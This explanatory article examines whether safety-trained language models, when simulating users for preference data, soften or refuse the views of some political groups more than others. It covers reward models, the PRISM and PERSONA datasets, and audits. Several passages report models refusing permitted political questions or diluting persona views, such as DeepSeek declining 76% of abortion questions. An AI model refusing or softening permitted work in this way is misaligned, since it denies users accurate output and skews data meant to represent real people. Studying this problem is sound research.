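# Political asymmetry in preference data written by safety-trained language models

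## What is synthetic preference data, and why do models play the users?

Synthetic preference data are records of which answers people would like, produced by a language model standing in for them. For example, a developer might tell a model to play a churchgoing conservative from a rural county, then show it two answers to a question about whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. One answer gives the case for admitting fewer. The other is mostly about what immigrants contribute and includes a warning against generalising. The model picks one, and the developer's software stores the choice as a rural, religious conservative's preference, though no such person took part.

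The model that writes such data is called the generator. The description it receives is a persona, and a generator playing a persona is a simulated user. Researchers use simulated users to train and test systems meant to serve people who disagree about politics, religion and culture. The data are useful only to the extent that the simulated users' picks resemble those of the people the personas describe, and the way developers train generators is one reason to doubt that they do.

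### From raw text to a reward

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text and writes by repeatedly sampling from them. Developers turn it into a chatbot in stages, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the later stages. Pretraining on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the start of a sermon, for example, it writes more of the sermon. Instruction training then teaches it to answer requests by showing it examples paired with good replies. Developers next train it on preferences because, as Lambert points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier for both people and models than writing a good one.

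In these later stages, developers also use safety tuning to teach the model to refuse, soften or avoid content they consider harmful. Almost every chatbot capable enough to serve as a generator has gone through it.

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one a user preferred. The preferred answer need not be good, only better than the other, so a pair can reveal a taste only if the two answers differ on it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some users want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but if both candidate replies are secular, the choice between them doesn't show which kind the user wanted.

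A reward model learns from many such pairs. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher the more users would like the answer. The usual link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B with rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B), the probability that a user prefers A is

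$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a probability of about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

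Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores from recorded choices. The reward model starts with poor scores, the formula turns them into a probability for each recorded choice, and training adjusts the model to make those choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of this probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the recorded choice is A and 1.31 when it is B. Each recorded choice of B therefore moves the two scores closer together or, once they are equal, moves B's score further above A's.

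The finished reward model scores the chatbot's answers in place of the users, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model, but it still assumes the Bradley-Terry formula, as *PAL* notes (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024).

### One score for people who disagree

The formula has no term for the person choosing. Suppose 73 users out of 100 firmly prefer answer A on immigration and 27 firmly prefer B. The reward model that best fits these choices scores A one point above B. It would give the same scores if all 100 users were undecided and each chose A with probability 0.73. Chen and colleagues describe the assumption as one preference shared by everybody, with disagreement as noise around it. A chatbot trained against these scores learns to write A, even for the 27 who prefer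 B. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, warns that training toward an "average" user in this way risks flattening the diversity of views in a society.

Having models play the users could leave out much of the disagreement among real people. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot prompts and chose among four answers to each, some deliberately written to favor one end of a scale of values. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. In every country, people were spread across all four combinations. But the English answers of 21 leading models were almost all secular and self-expressive, a combination that contained only 41% of the people's scores.

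*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known collection of such disagreement in live conversation. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who filled in a survey, described their values in their own words, and then talked to chatbots. Participants were asked to spend some conversations on their values and some on issues that divide their community, and could otherwise talk about whatever they liked. Up to four models from a pool of 21 replied to each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the model they rated highest. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

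An ordinary set of preference pairs lacks those profiles. With them, researchers can build a pluralistic reward model, which gives different scores for different people or groups. There are three main designs.

The simplest way to personalize a reward model is to give it a description of the user along with the prompt and the answer. The reward becomes r(x, A, u), where u might be "retired teacher, Catholic, lives in Ohio". Such descriptions don't help much in predicting what someone will like. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) gave language models demographic descriptions of PRISM participants and had them predict the participants' choices. The models were right 54% to 55% of the time with the descriptions and 52% to 54% without them, where guessing gives 50%.

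PAL, the system of Chen and colleagues, does without descriptions. It places answers in a mathematical space and assumes that each user has an ideal point there and tends to prefer the nearer of two answers. Learning a separate point for every user would take far more choices than most users ever make. So PAL learns a small number K of prototype points, which all users share, and locates each user i as a weighted mix of them:

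$$a^{(i)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{(i)} p_k$$

Here each p is a prototype, and a user's weights w are never negative and add up to 1. With two prototypes, a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 is much closer to the first. Training finds the prototypes that best explain the recorded choices, and they have no labels such as "conservative" or "secular". For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only that user's weights from a few choices. Before the first choice, it can treat the new user as the average of earlier users.

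A third approach infers a written profile from the user's past choices. Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, starts with perhaps five to fifteen pairs of answers the user has compared. A language model predicts which answer the user preferred in each pair and writes an explanation. The method discards the explanations behind wrong predictions and keeps the set that best predicts the user's other choices. The model writes a short persona from these explanations, and the method adds the most informative past choices as examples. The final prompt, which a person can read and check, guides the judgement of new pairs.

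Neither PAL nor a written profile on its own predicts individual choices very well. On the PRISM portion of a benchmark that Ryan and colleagues built, PAL scored 57% with one small model and 54% with a slightly larger one. SynthesizeMe's prompts, which combine the profile with past choices, reached 57% with a 70-billion-parameter model that had no extra training. Ryan and colleagues got their best results by combining such prompts with a fine-tuned reward model. The benchmark is deliberately hard because it keeps only pairs on which several model judges disagreed. In live use, the gains from knowing the individual look small. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and had them choose blind among four chatbots. Participants preferred the one fine-tuned on their own past ratings in 31.8% of trials, against 28.5% for one fine-tuned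 on everybody's pooled ratings and 22.0% for an off-the-shelf model. A model that received a description or summary of the user in its prompt came last with 17.7%, largely because it wrote shorter replies. Many users evidently lose little when a model is trained on pooled ratings. However, these results are averaged over all topics, so they don't show what happens on questions where political groups want opposite things.

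### The appeal of simulated users

Pluralistic designs need many choices from many kinds of people, and real people are expensive. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at between $1 and $10 or more, and the cost of one from a model at less than a cent. Lambert says a modest contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 over six weeks. Academic projects pay less. PRISM paid its participants £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, which comes to about £15,750 in all, or 23 pence a rating, before recruitment fees and the researchers' own time. But collecting ten times the data from people would cost ten times as much, while generating it with a model would add little to the cost.

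Simulated users can also represent groups that human datasets barely cover. PRISM's British and American samples aimed at 300 people each, which leaves at most a handful in any narrow group. Its participants all spoke English, and as a whole they lean White, Western and educated. Its standard background questions cover religion but not party or ideology, which limits its use for studying politics. With simulated users, a developer can create five hundred rural evangelicals or Marxist pensioners by writing a description. *Persona Generators* (2026), which describes an automatic method for producing varied personas, makes this case for testing products against unusual users as well as average ones. It also acknowledges that covering the whole range of opinion means bringing out hostile or antisocial personas that training on human feedback usually suppresses, and it advises developers to use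 synthetic personas alongside human participants rather than in their place.

Simulated users also make studies easier to repeat, because they are always available and do not change from one to the next. A researcher with a new chatbot cannot test its answers on the same 1,500 people under the same conditions. Kirk's team got about a third of them to return. Repeatability was the main argument for PERSONA, a dataset of choices by 1,586 invented Americans (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024).

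People still supply some preference data. Zhang and colleagues later gathered 233,319 comparisons from people in their five countries. According to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that synthetic preferences perform comparably. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the mix of human and AI preferences used to train the latest models.

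In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues directly tested how well simulated users can replace real ones. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, play each returning participant, using that person's background, statement of values and instructions for how an AI should behave. The popularity of the four chatbots among simulated users correlated with their popularity among real ones at 0.98 or higher, but the simulated users were much less accurate about individual preferences. They named a participant's favourite chatbot 40.1% of the time after reading that person's actual conversations and 32.3% of the time after holding their own, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time, so people's inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

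The simulated users also raised different topics from real people. When told to raise something controversial, people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to Britain, while simulated users tended to raise remote work and universal basic income. Kirk and colleagues attribute the avoidance to safety tuning, which is plausible, but they ran no generator without safety tuning for comparison. They also did not examine whether the simulation misrepresented left-wing or right-wing participants more. They tested a single model with plain prompting, and a more capable model or a more elaborate method may imitate people better.

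Some errors in synthetic data do more harm than others. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates that human preferences have high noise and low bias, and synthetic preferences the reverse. Noise averages out as the dataset grows. Some biases are also easy to remove. GPT-4o strongly favoured whichever chatbot came first in its prompt, but a developer can correct for that by shuffling the order. If a model softened the views of religious conservatives, neither shuffling nor more data would fix it, because every such persona would be softened in the same direction. All three pluralistic designs would then use the softened choices as a record of what religious conservatives want.

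The question is therefore whether safety-trained generators mute the views of some political and cultural groups more than those of others when they play users. If so, does a reward model trained on their choices drift toward the generators' politics, even when its developers built it to represent people who disagree?

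## What counts as politically asymmetric sanitization, and how can it be measured?

A generator sanitizes a simulated user when it makes that user's views milder or rarer than the views of the real people the persona describes. The sanitization is politically asymmetric if it affects the views of some political groups more than others. Measuring either requires comparing simulated people with real ones, but many studies of models' politics include no real people.

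### Four errors

The most visible error is refusal, where the generator declines to speak or choose for the persona. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer political questions more often when the prompt included a conservative biography than when it included a liberal one.

Softening keeps the persona on the same side of the issue but weakens the view. For example, a persona who would write that politicians sold out the town over immigration ends up expressing concerns about the pace of change.

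Substitution replaces the persona's position with the generator's default, which is the position it takes without a persona. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol play 640 Koreans and answer questions from national surveys. One question, about work and family, offered two positions, and 100% of the simulated Koreans chose the same one. The model also chose it 100% of the time without a persona, while 61% of real Koreans did.

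Exaggeration, the opposite of sanitization, makes simulated users more extreme or more stereotyped than real ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes three models that received each survey respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the human ones. Simulated answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were also 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as in human samples.

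A researcher can count refusals from the generator's output alone, given a rule for borderline cases. The other three errors need a human reference, meaning answers, posts or choices from real members of the group. For example, "I'd like somewhat lower immigration" is accurate for one conservative and softened for another, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine models reply to social media posts in the manner of particular users and compared the results with real users' replies. For nearly every model, a toxicity score was among the features that best separated the two. This ranking is evidence that models get hostility wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model or human replies were more toxic. Pagan and colleagues also did not split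 it by party, so it can't show whose hostility the models remove.

The same model can understate or exaggerate partisanship depending on the persona it is given. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, matched simulated users one-to-one with 1,186 real users of X and had them reply to the same posts. When DeepSeek knew only that a user leaned Republican, about 45% of its replies took the Republican side. When it saw the user's profile and past posts instead, the figure rose to 95%. But the extra detail also reduced the share of neutral replies written for neutral users from 71% to 13%. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Full personas produced a wider gap in feelings toward the two American parties than a national survey had found. Removing the statement about partisan feeling brought the gap down to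 the survey's value, and removing more political details pushed it below. A measured rate of sanitization therefore applies to a specific combination of model, persona format and prompt, and may not hold for the same model given a longer biography.

### A model of substitution

Substitution is the easiest of the three hidden errors to write down. Let P be the share of real people in group g who prefer a given answer, Q the share of simulated people in that group who prefer it, and D the share of the time the generator prefers it without a persona. Suppose the generator reproduces the group's real answer most of the time and falls back on its default in a fraction s of cases. Then

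$$Q_g = (1 - s_g)\,P_g + s_g\,D$$

The fraction s is the group's substitution rate. At s = 0 the simulated group matches the real one, and at s = 1 the persona has no effect. Solving for s gives

$$s_g = \frac{P_g - Q_g}{P_g - D}$$

and the asymmetry between two groups a and b is the difference between their rates, s<sub>a</sub> − s<sub>b</sub>.

Imagine that 80% of conservatives and 20% of liberals prefer an answer arguing for less immigration, and that the generator's default is also 20%. Let s be 0.5 for both groups. The simulated conservatives then come out at 50%, which is 30 points too low, while the simulated liberals come out at exactly 20%. The substitution rates are equal and the asymmetry is zero, yet all the damage falls on conservatives. The error in a group's data is

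$$Q_g - P_g = s_g\,(D - P_g)$$

so it depends on the group's distance from the default as much as on its substitution rate. The secular lean that Zhang and colleagues found in models suggests that the distance is much greater for religious traditionalists than for secular liberals. A reward model trained on the data would inherit the error whether or not the rates differed.

The method also cannot measure s for the liberals in the example, because the fallback and the true share are both 20%. Their simulated share would be 20% at any value of s, and the formula for s would divide zero by zero. A generator that ignored liberal personas completely would therefore appear to simulate them perfectly.

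Questions on which a group's true share is close to the default are almost as bad. Suppose the true share is 50%, the default is 45% and the simulated share is 48%, so that s is 0.4. The estimate rises to 0.63 if the survey overstates the group's share by three points, and falls to −0.5 if it understates the share by the same amount. Comparing substitution rates across parties therefore requires questions on which both parties are far from the default. When a generator's defaults lean left, few questions meet that condition for liberals.

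Jang and colleagues published all three quantities for eight questions, but only for Koreans as a whole, not for separate political groups. The table gives the percentage choosing the first of two positions. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to their figures.

| Question | Real people (P) | Simulated people (Q) | No persona (D) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental priority | 68 | 90 | 100 | 0.69 |
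| Environmental means | 54 | 43 | 18 | 0.31 |
| Climate strategy | 70 | 97 | 1 | −0.39 |
| Climate technology | 51 | 12 | 100 | −0.80 |
| Work and family | 61 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Education and care | 58 | 79 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Economic support | 56 | 11 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Housing | 53 | 98 | 49 | −11.25 |

On five questions, the simulated public's answers fall between the real public's and the default, or match the default, as the substitution model predicts. On the two climate questions, the persona moves GPT-6 Sol's answers away from its default and past the real public's. A negative s indicates exaggeration or some other error that substitution can't describe. The housing figure is meaningless because the default is only four points from the public's view.

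Other results from Jang and colleagues count against a pure substitution explanation. If a generator diluted every group at the same rate, it would shrink the differences between groups but keep their direction. The simulated groups instead matched the direction of the real difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. Variety within groups also largely disappeared. On the original questionnaire, two simulated people of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the identical pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. The substitution rate would not show this loss of variety because it measures averages, and a group's average can be right even when nearly everyone in it holds the same view.

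Researchers who can't afford a large survey can use cheaper checks. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, asked models how harmful a claim would seem to men, to women and to people on average. The average should fall between the other two, but it did so for at least 80% of the claims in only 12 of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt they tried. Failing this check is informative, but passing it is only weak reassurance, because a generator that shifted its ratings for all three groups toward its default at the same rate would keep the average in the middle and pass every time.

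### Distance moved and closeness to the target

Many audits measure steerability, or how far a persona moves a model's stance, without using a human reference. In spring 2026, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues tested seven commercial models, each from a different developer, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3 (*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, 2026). They wrote 12 personas covering four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths each, plus a baseline with no persona. Each model answered 70 agree-or-disagree items ten times under each of the 13 conditions, giving 63,700 responses in total. Scores on each axis ran from 0 to 100, where 100 was the most left-wing or the most progressive.

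The persona explained about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the model explained less than 3% of either. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because they chose personas that span the political map. Still, the results would have clearly revealed a model that ignored its personas.

They then measured displacement and proximity for each of the most extreme personas. Displacement is how far the model moved from its baseline on the plane of economic and social scores. Proximity is how far the model still was from the end of the axis that the persona pointed to, so a lower number means it was closer.

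| Extreme persona | Distance moved | Distance left to target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Socially libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |
| Socially authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |

The models moved farther when playing the economic right than the economic left, but their final positions matched the left persona better. The two measures give different results because six of the seven models began left of centre on economics, and all seven began on the progressive side of the social axis. Suppose a model starts at 65 on a scale where 0 is the right end and 100 is the left end. If it stops 10 points short of each end, it has moved 25 points left for one persona and 55 points right for the other, even though it followed both equally well.

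Starting points explain the asymmetry on the economic axis but not on the social one, where the models moved further toward the authoritarian target and also ended closer to it. They also cast doubt on earlier claims that models are easier to push rightward. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) ran seven openly downloadable models with 200,000 personas and found that right-authoritarian cues produced larger shifts than left-libertarian ones in most comparisons. Starting points could account for much of that difference, but not for why three of the four smallest models moved right on economics when given a left-libertarian cue.

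Neither displacement nor proximity detects sanitization. The target in Bućan and colleagues' audit is the end of a questionnaire's scale, but not all economic conservatives hold views that extreme. A model that stops 11 points short might be softening a hardliner's views or exaggerating an ordinary Republican's. The audit establishes that personas can move models a long way in every direction, which a generator needs, but not whether the models' answers match those of the people they portray.

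More extreme personas did not always produce more extreme views. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most radical economic-left persona than under the version one step milder. Hedging doesn't explain this, since 1.92% of answers under the radical persona were neutral, compared with 37.93% at baseline. Bućan and colleagues consider safety guardrails and a ceiling learned in training as possible causes, but their data can't separate the two.

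In a follow-up with two-part personas, all seven models came closer to their targets when playing left-wing progressives and right-wing traditionalists than when playing left-wing traditionalists or right-wing progressives. The average difference was between 5.8 and 12.9 points. Models may therefore simulate a devout trade unionist less accurately than a secular socialist or a conservative churchgoer, although some of the difference could arise because the questionnaire's items link the two axes.

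The audit found almost no refusals, but its prompt required one of five labels for every item, which gave the models little chance to refuse. To check whether that mattered, Bućan and colleagues ran a pilot that let the model answer "REFUSE". It did so in 5 of 420 cases (1.19%). The pilot covered only DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 under three extreme personas, not including the economic right, so it can't support a general claim that safety-trained models rarely refuse to play partisans.

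### Choosing a label and writing a reply

Forced-choice questions also hide softening, because a model can choose "strongly agree" for a persona and then write a mild, carefully qualified letter in that persona's name. The right test for synthetic preference data depends on what the model is used for. Picking between two answers resembles filling in a questionnaire, but when the model writes the persona's opinions or the candidate answers, a researcher has to examine the text.

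Even the political label a model receives depends on the test's format. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a 62-item online quiz, in 300 versions that varied the language, instructions, answer format and order of the options. Changing the language, instructions or answer format moved the scores, as did asking for free-text reasoning before the choice. The study also showed that a model can look moderate by accident, because random guessing, or always picking the first option, averages out to the exact centre of the compass once the order of the options varies. A small model near the centre may therefore not be responding to the content.

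The generator's default position D also depends on the kind of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that models which leaned left on a questionnaire voted like moderates on real Swiss referendums. A researcher who estimates s should therefore measure D in the same format as Q.

### Answers that go missing on one side

Researchers often drop refused answers before computing an average. Suppose 40 of 100 simulated conservatives should hold a strong view, and the generator refuses to voice it for 20 of those 40. Dropping the refusals leaves 80 answers, 20 of them strong, so the share of strong views falls from 40% to 25% even though the generator softened none of the answers it gave. Scoring refusals as neutral does no better, because it records people with strong views as moderates.

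*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) shows how much the scoring of refusals matters. The study covers chatbots talking to partisans rather than playing them, but the arithmetic is the same. In 7,500 scripted conversations, users revealed a political identity and then asked for a view. On abortion, DeepSeek's model declined 76% of the time, counting replies that set out both sides and endorsed neither. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its remaining answers averaged 0.09 for strongly conservative users and reached 8.21 at the liberal end. Scoring the refusals as 5 makes the model look moderate.

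Timoneda proposes reporting refusals separately for each group and then calculating how much the missing answers could change the result. In the conservative example, the 20 missing answers could all be strong or all be mild, so the true share lies between 20% and 40%. GPT-5.5 declined only 7% of the abortion questions, and it clearly tended to move toward the user's side even under worst-case assumptions about the missing answers. Under the same assumptions, DeepSeek could have shifted in either direction.

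Small changes in the prompt can also affect which answers are missing. In the Swiss study, Gemini refused 98% of referendum questions with a brief German prompt and 13% when the prompt included the full context.

### The lean of the judge

Measuring softening requires rating text, usually with another model. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested three such judges on one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced response. On a scale from −100 (fully right-wing) to 100 (fully left-wing), the left-leaning response averaged 50.1, the right-leaning response −62.3 and the balanced response 15.5. The judges gave the balanced response nearly identical scores, so agreement among judges does not prove that they are neutral. However, the test used only one response of each kind and had no human ratings of them, so the skew may come partly from the responses themselves.

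Evidence from labelling tasks is mixed. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) found that models' labels for comments about LGBTQ+ people agreed more with Democratic and independent raters than with Republican ones. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with human raters on four datasets and found that a text's ambiguity predicted disagreement better than the raters' demographic group did. Both findings could be right, because a model's labels may match one party's views on a single charged topic and show little demographic pattern elsewhere.

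A constant lean in the judge does little harm if the same judge scores both the simulated text and the human reference, because it cancels in the comparison. A judge that exaggerates differences on one side of the scale does more harm, because it could make equal softening look larger for conservatives or make an accurate simulation of a conservative look like a caricature. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends checking a model's errors separately for each class of text against a human-labelled sample. For this question, the classes should include left-wing and right-wing texts of similar intensity.

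### When the groups really differ

A politically neutral rule can produce unequal outcomes. Conservatives on social media have faced more suspensions than liberals, but in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, Mosleh (2024) points out that they also shared more misinformation, so a neutral policy could have produced the gap. The difference in behaviour also appears when ordinary users, rather than professional fact-checkers, rate the posts. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used ratings on which a politically diverse group of X users had agreed, and found that 2.3 times as many Republican as Democratic posts were flagged as misleading.

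The equivalent for sanitization would be a generator that strips insults from everyone, and so removes more from the party whose supporters insult people more. On X during the 2024 US election, the difference between the parties was tiny. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F\*\*\* You Biden*, scored 261,501 posts for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and found a median of 0.144 for Republican posts and 0.129 for Democratic ones. In random pairs with one post from each party, the Republican post was more toxic only 1.4 percentage points more often than the Democratic one. In replies to the other party, Democrats had the higher median, at 0.263 compared with 0.237 for Republicans. A human reference made of posts would therefore give a different baseline from one made of replies, and neither gap is large enough to justify a big difference in how much a generator softens each party's language.

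A generator that removes all insults produces sanitized data, because it misrepresents the people who use them. If one political group uses more insults than the other, the data misrepresent that group more. Finding out whether the generator also treats the groups differently requires a matched test, which gives it equally hostile material from both sides and compares how much of the hostility remains.

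## At which steps can the generator's politics enter the data?

A set of preference pairs records who the users are, what they ask, which two answers they see and which one they prefer. In most synthetic datasets a language model generates several of these, and a political lean distorts the data differently at each step. The model may generate too few conservative users but still portray them accurately. Adding more conservatives won't fix the data if the model gives them only mild answers to choose between.

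PERSONA, the dataset of choices by invented Americans, has the easiest pipeline to inspect because Castricato and colleagues published their prompts, sample profiles and checks. It has 1,586 personas, 3,868 prompts and 317,200 preference pairs, or 200 pairs per persona. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did nearly all of the writing and judging. Newer models have replaced it, but later pipelines still use a model for most of the same tasks. Castricato and colleagues did not test the individual steps for political lean, so we can say what a lean would do at each step but not how large any effect was.

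### Inventing the people

Each persona starts from the American Community Survey, whose public files contain individual people's answers, so the persona's combination of age, income and household has some basis in a real person's life. GPT-4 then discards the profiles it classifies as inconsistent, about 8.5% of the candidates. A political lean could make it reject some kinds of people more often than others, such as a highly paid tradesman without a degree or a mother of four at 25. But the low discard rate limits this effect. Even if every discarded profile came from a group that made up 40% of the candidates, that group would still make up 34% of those kept.

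GPT-4 has more freedom in the next step. Software draws personality scores from published statistics, and quirks and core values from a handwritten list. GPT-4 then fills in the open-ended traits. The finished profile has up to 33 attributes, including religion, ideology and political views. The Census Bureau's survey covers none of those three, and Castricato and colleagues do not explain how they filled in those attributes. At least some entries look as if a model wrote them freely. For example, one sample persona is a ten-year-old girl whose ideology is "Believes in fairness and kindness".

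If GPT-4 wrote the personas' political entries, it also determined how many conservatives the dataset would contain. That number matters most for a reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices, where a smaller group has less influence. A pluralistic reward model that takes the persona as input could still learn conservatives' preferences from a small number of conservative personas, provided they chose as real conservatives would.

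### Writing the questions and answers

PERSONA's prompts come from PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. Castricato and colleagues dropped every prompt that lacked a question mark or had fewer than five words, then used GPT-4 to remove those it classified as uncontroversial. This left 3,868 of the original 8,011. The classification depends on which questions GPT-4 treats as settled. If it treated the morality of divorce as settled, for example, the filter would remove questions about it, along with the views of religious traditionalists who disagree. The question-mark rule might also have a political effect, since it removes people who opened by stating an opinion, but nobody has checked whether they lean left or right.

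Castricato and colleagues had the software pair prompts with personas at random so that a reward model couldn't predict people's opinions from the topics they raise.

GPT-4 first answers each prompt without seeing the persona. This answer is GPT-4's default position, though Castricato and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for what a "representative" user would want. GPT-4 then reads the persona, criticizes the answer from that person's point of view and rewrites it. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the preferred one. Several answers sampled from one model might barely differ, because all the strong models available had already gone through preference training. Rewriting gives each pair a difference related to the persona.

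Suppose the default answer on immigration leans left and the persona is a rural conservative who wants far fewer immigrants. A left-leaning generator might only add a sentence about border security. The dataset would record that the conservative prefers this version, as a real one probably would, but it would contain no answer that argues outright for restricting immigration. The reward model would learn that this user likes answers slightly to the right of the default, but there would be no evidence about answers further right.

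The instructions encourage this kind of softening even if the generator has no political leaning. They tell GPT-4 not to refer to the persona's exact attributes and to "Remain subtle and indirect". A blunt persona therefore gets an indirect answer, whichever party it supports. If conservatives are further from the default than liberals, the same softening will leave conservative personas with answers further from what they want.

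For every persona, PERSONA's labels mark GPT-4's default response as rejected, even when it is already close to what a liberal one wants. If the default leans left, the labels in many of the liberals' pairs would therefore reflect something other than politics, and the labels would not lean left across all personas.

A reward model is most likely to learn a preference for short answers instead of anyone's views. In the prompt for the criticism, the persona "prefers short answers", and the prompt for the rewrite requires fewer tokens (word fragments) than the original. The model could therefore match most of the labels by always choosing the shorter answer. Real users may not share this preference, since the prompted chatbot that came last with Kirk and colleagues' participants lost largely because its replies were shorter.

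### Two checks on the pairs

PERSONA assumes that a persona always prefers the answer rewritten for it. To test this, Castricato and colleagues had a model play the personas and choose between the original and rewritten answers. It chose the rewritten one 96% of the time.

However, GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. If it represents a rural conservative as someone with mild concerns about immigration, it will write a mild answer and then accept it. The 96% shows that GPT-4 represents each persona consistently, and perhaps that shorter answers are easy to recognize, but not that it represents the personas accurately.

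The figure is also an average over all personas. If conservatives made up 30% of the personas and accounted for all the disagreements, the assumption would fail for 13% of their pairs. Castricato and colleagues don't break the figure down by politics.

They also compared the models' choices with people's. They showed each of 80 participants, recruited online, one of 20 personas and asked which answers that person would prefer. Four participants judged each persona on ten questions, and the majority answer among three of them counted as the human answer. Agreement between GPT-4 and the participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

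But the participants were imitating the personas too. The instructions told them to enter the mindset of the person described and not to answer from their own preferences. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 and online workers draw similar conclusions from a profile. If both rely on the same stereotype of evangelicals, they will agree and both be wrong. A better test would recruit evangelicals, have them choose for themselves, and compare their choices with those of simulated users with the same profiles.

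Even real evangelicals could only choose between the answers GPT-4 had written. If both were too mild, their choice of the better one would appear to confirm the dataset. To detect the softening, a study would need to include a third answer written by someone who holds the view, or ask participants how well their preferred answer represents them.

Kirk and colleagues' follow-up to PRISM came closer to the right test, because GPT-4o played real people who had also rated the chatbots. GPT-4o did poorly at predicting each person's favourites, which suggests that a model can reach high agreement of the kind PERSONA reports and still make large errors about particular people.

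The same weakness affects PERSONA's use as a benchmark. A developer gives a chatbot a persona and a prompt, and a model judges whether the answer needs revision to suit that persona. A chatbot that has learned a softened version of conservatism could score well, because the judge might have learned the same version.

### What later pipelines changed

For *FSPO*, which shares an author with PERSONA, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) generated more than a million preferences with openly available models. To get more varied answers, they had a model list several viewpoints on a question and then write an answer from each. This is a more direct way to get a restrictionist answer than asking for a subtle revision, but the model still determines which viewpoints are listed and how strongly each is argued.

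They also replaced PERSONA's assumption about preferences with a procedure in which a model adds details to any persona too vague to favour one answer clearly, until it does. The model's political lean could affect which details it adds. For example, it might turn a churchgoer with no stated view on welfare into an advocate of generous benefits. Even a neutral model would remove undecided people, making the simulated public more opinionated than the real one.

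Singh and colleagues tested the result on real people, who preferred the personalized answers to ordinary ones 70% of the time, compared with 87% for simulated users. But they deliberately switched from controversial questions to general ones, so the test provides little evidence about politics. Some newer projects are even less political. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, simulate preferences about when an assistant should interrupt and how much it should do without asking. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) presents about 2,000 personas whose conversations are mostly about everyday requests, mathematics, coding and science.

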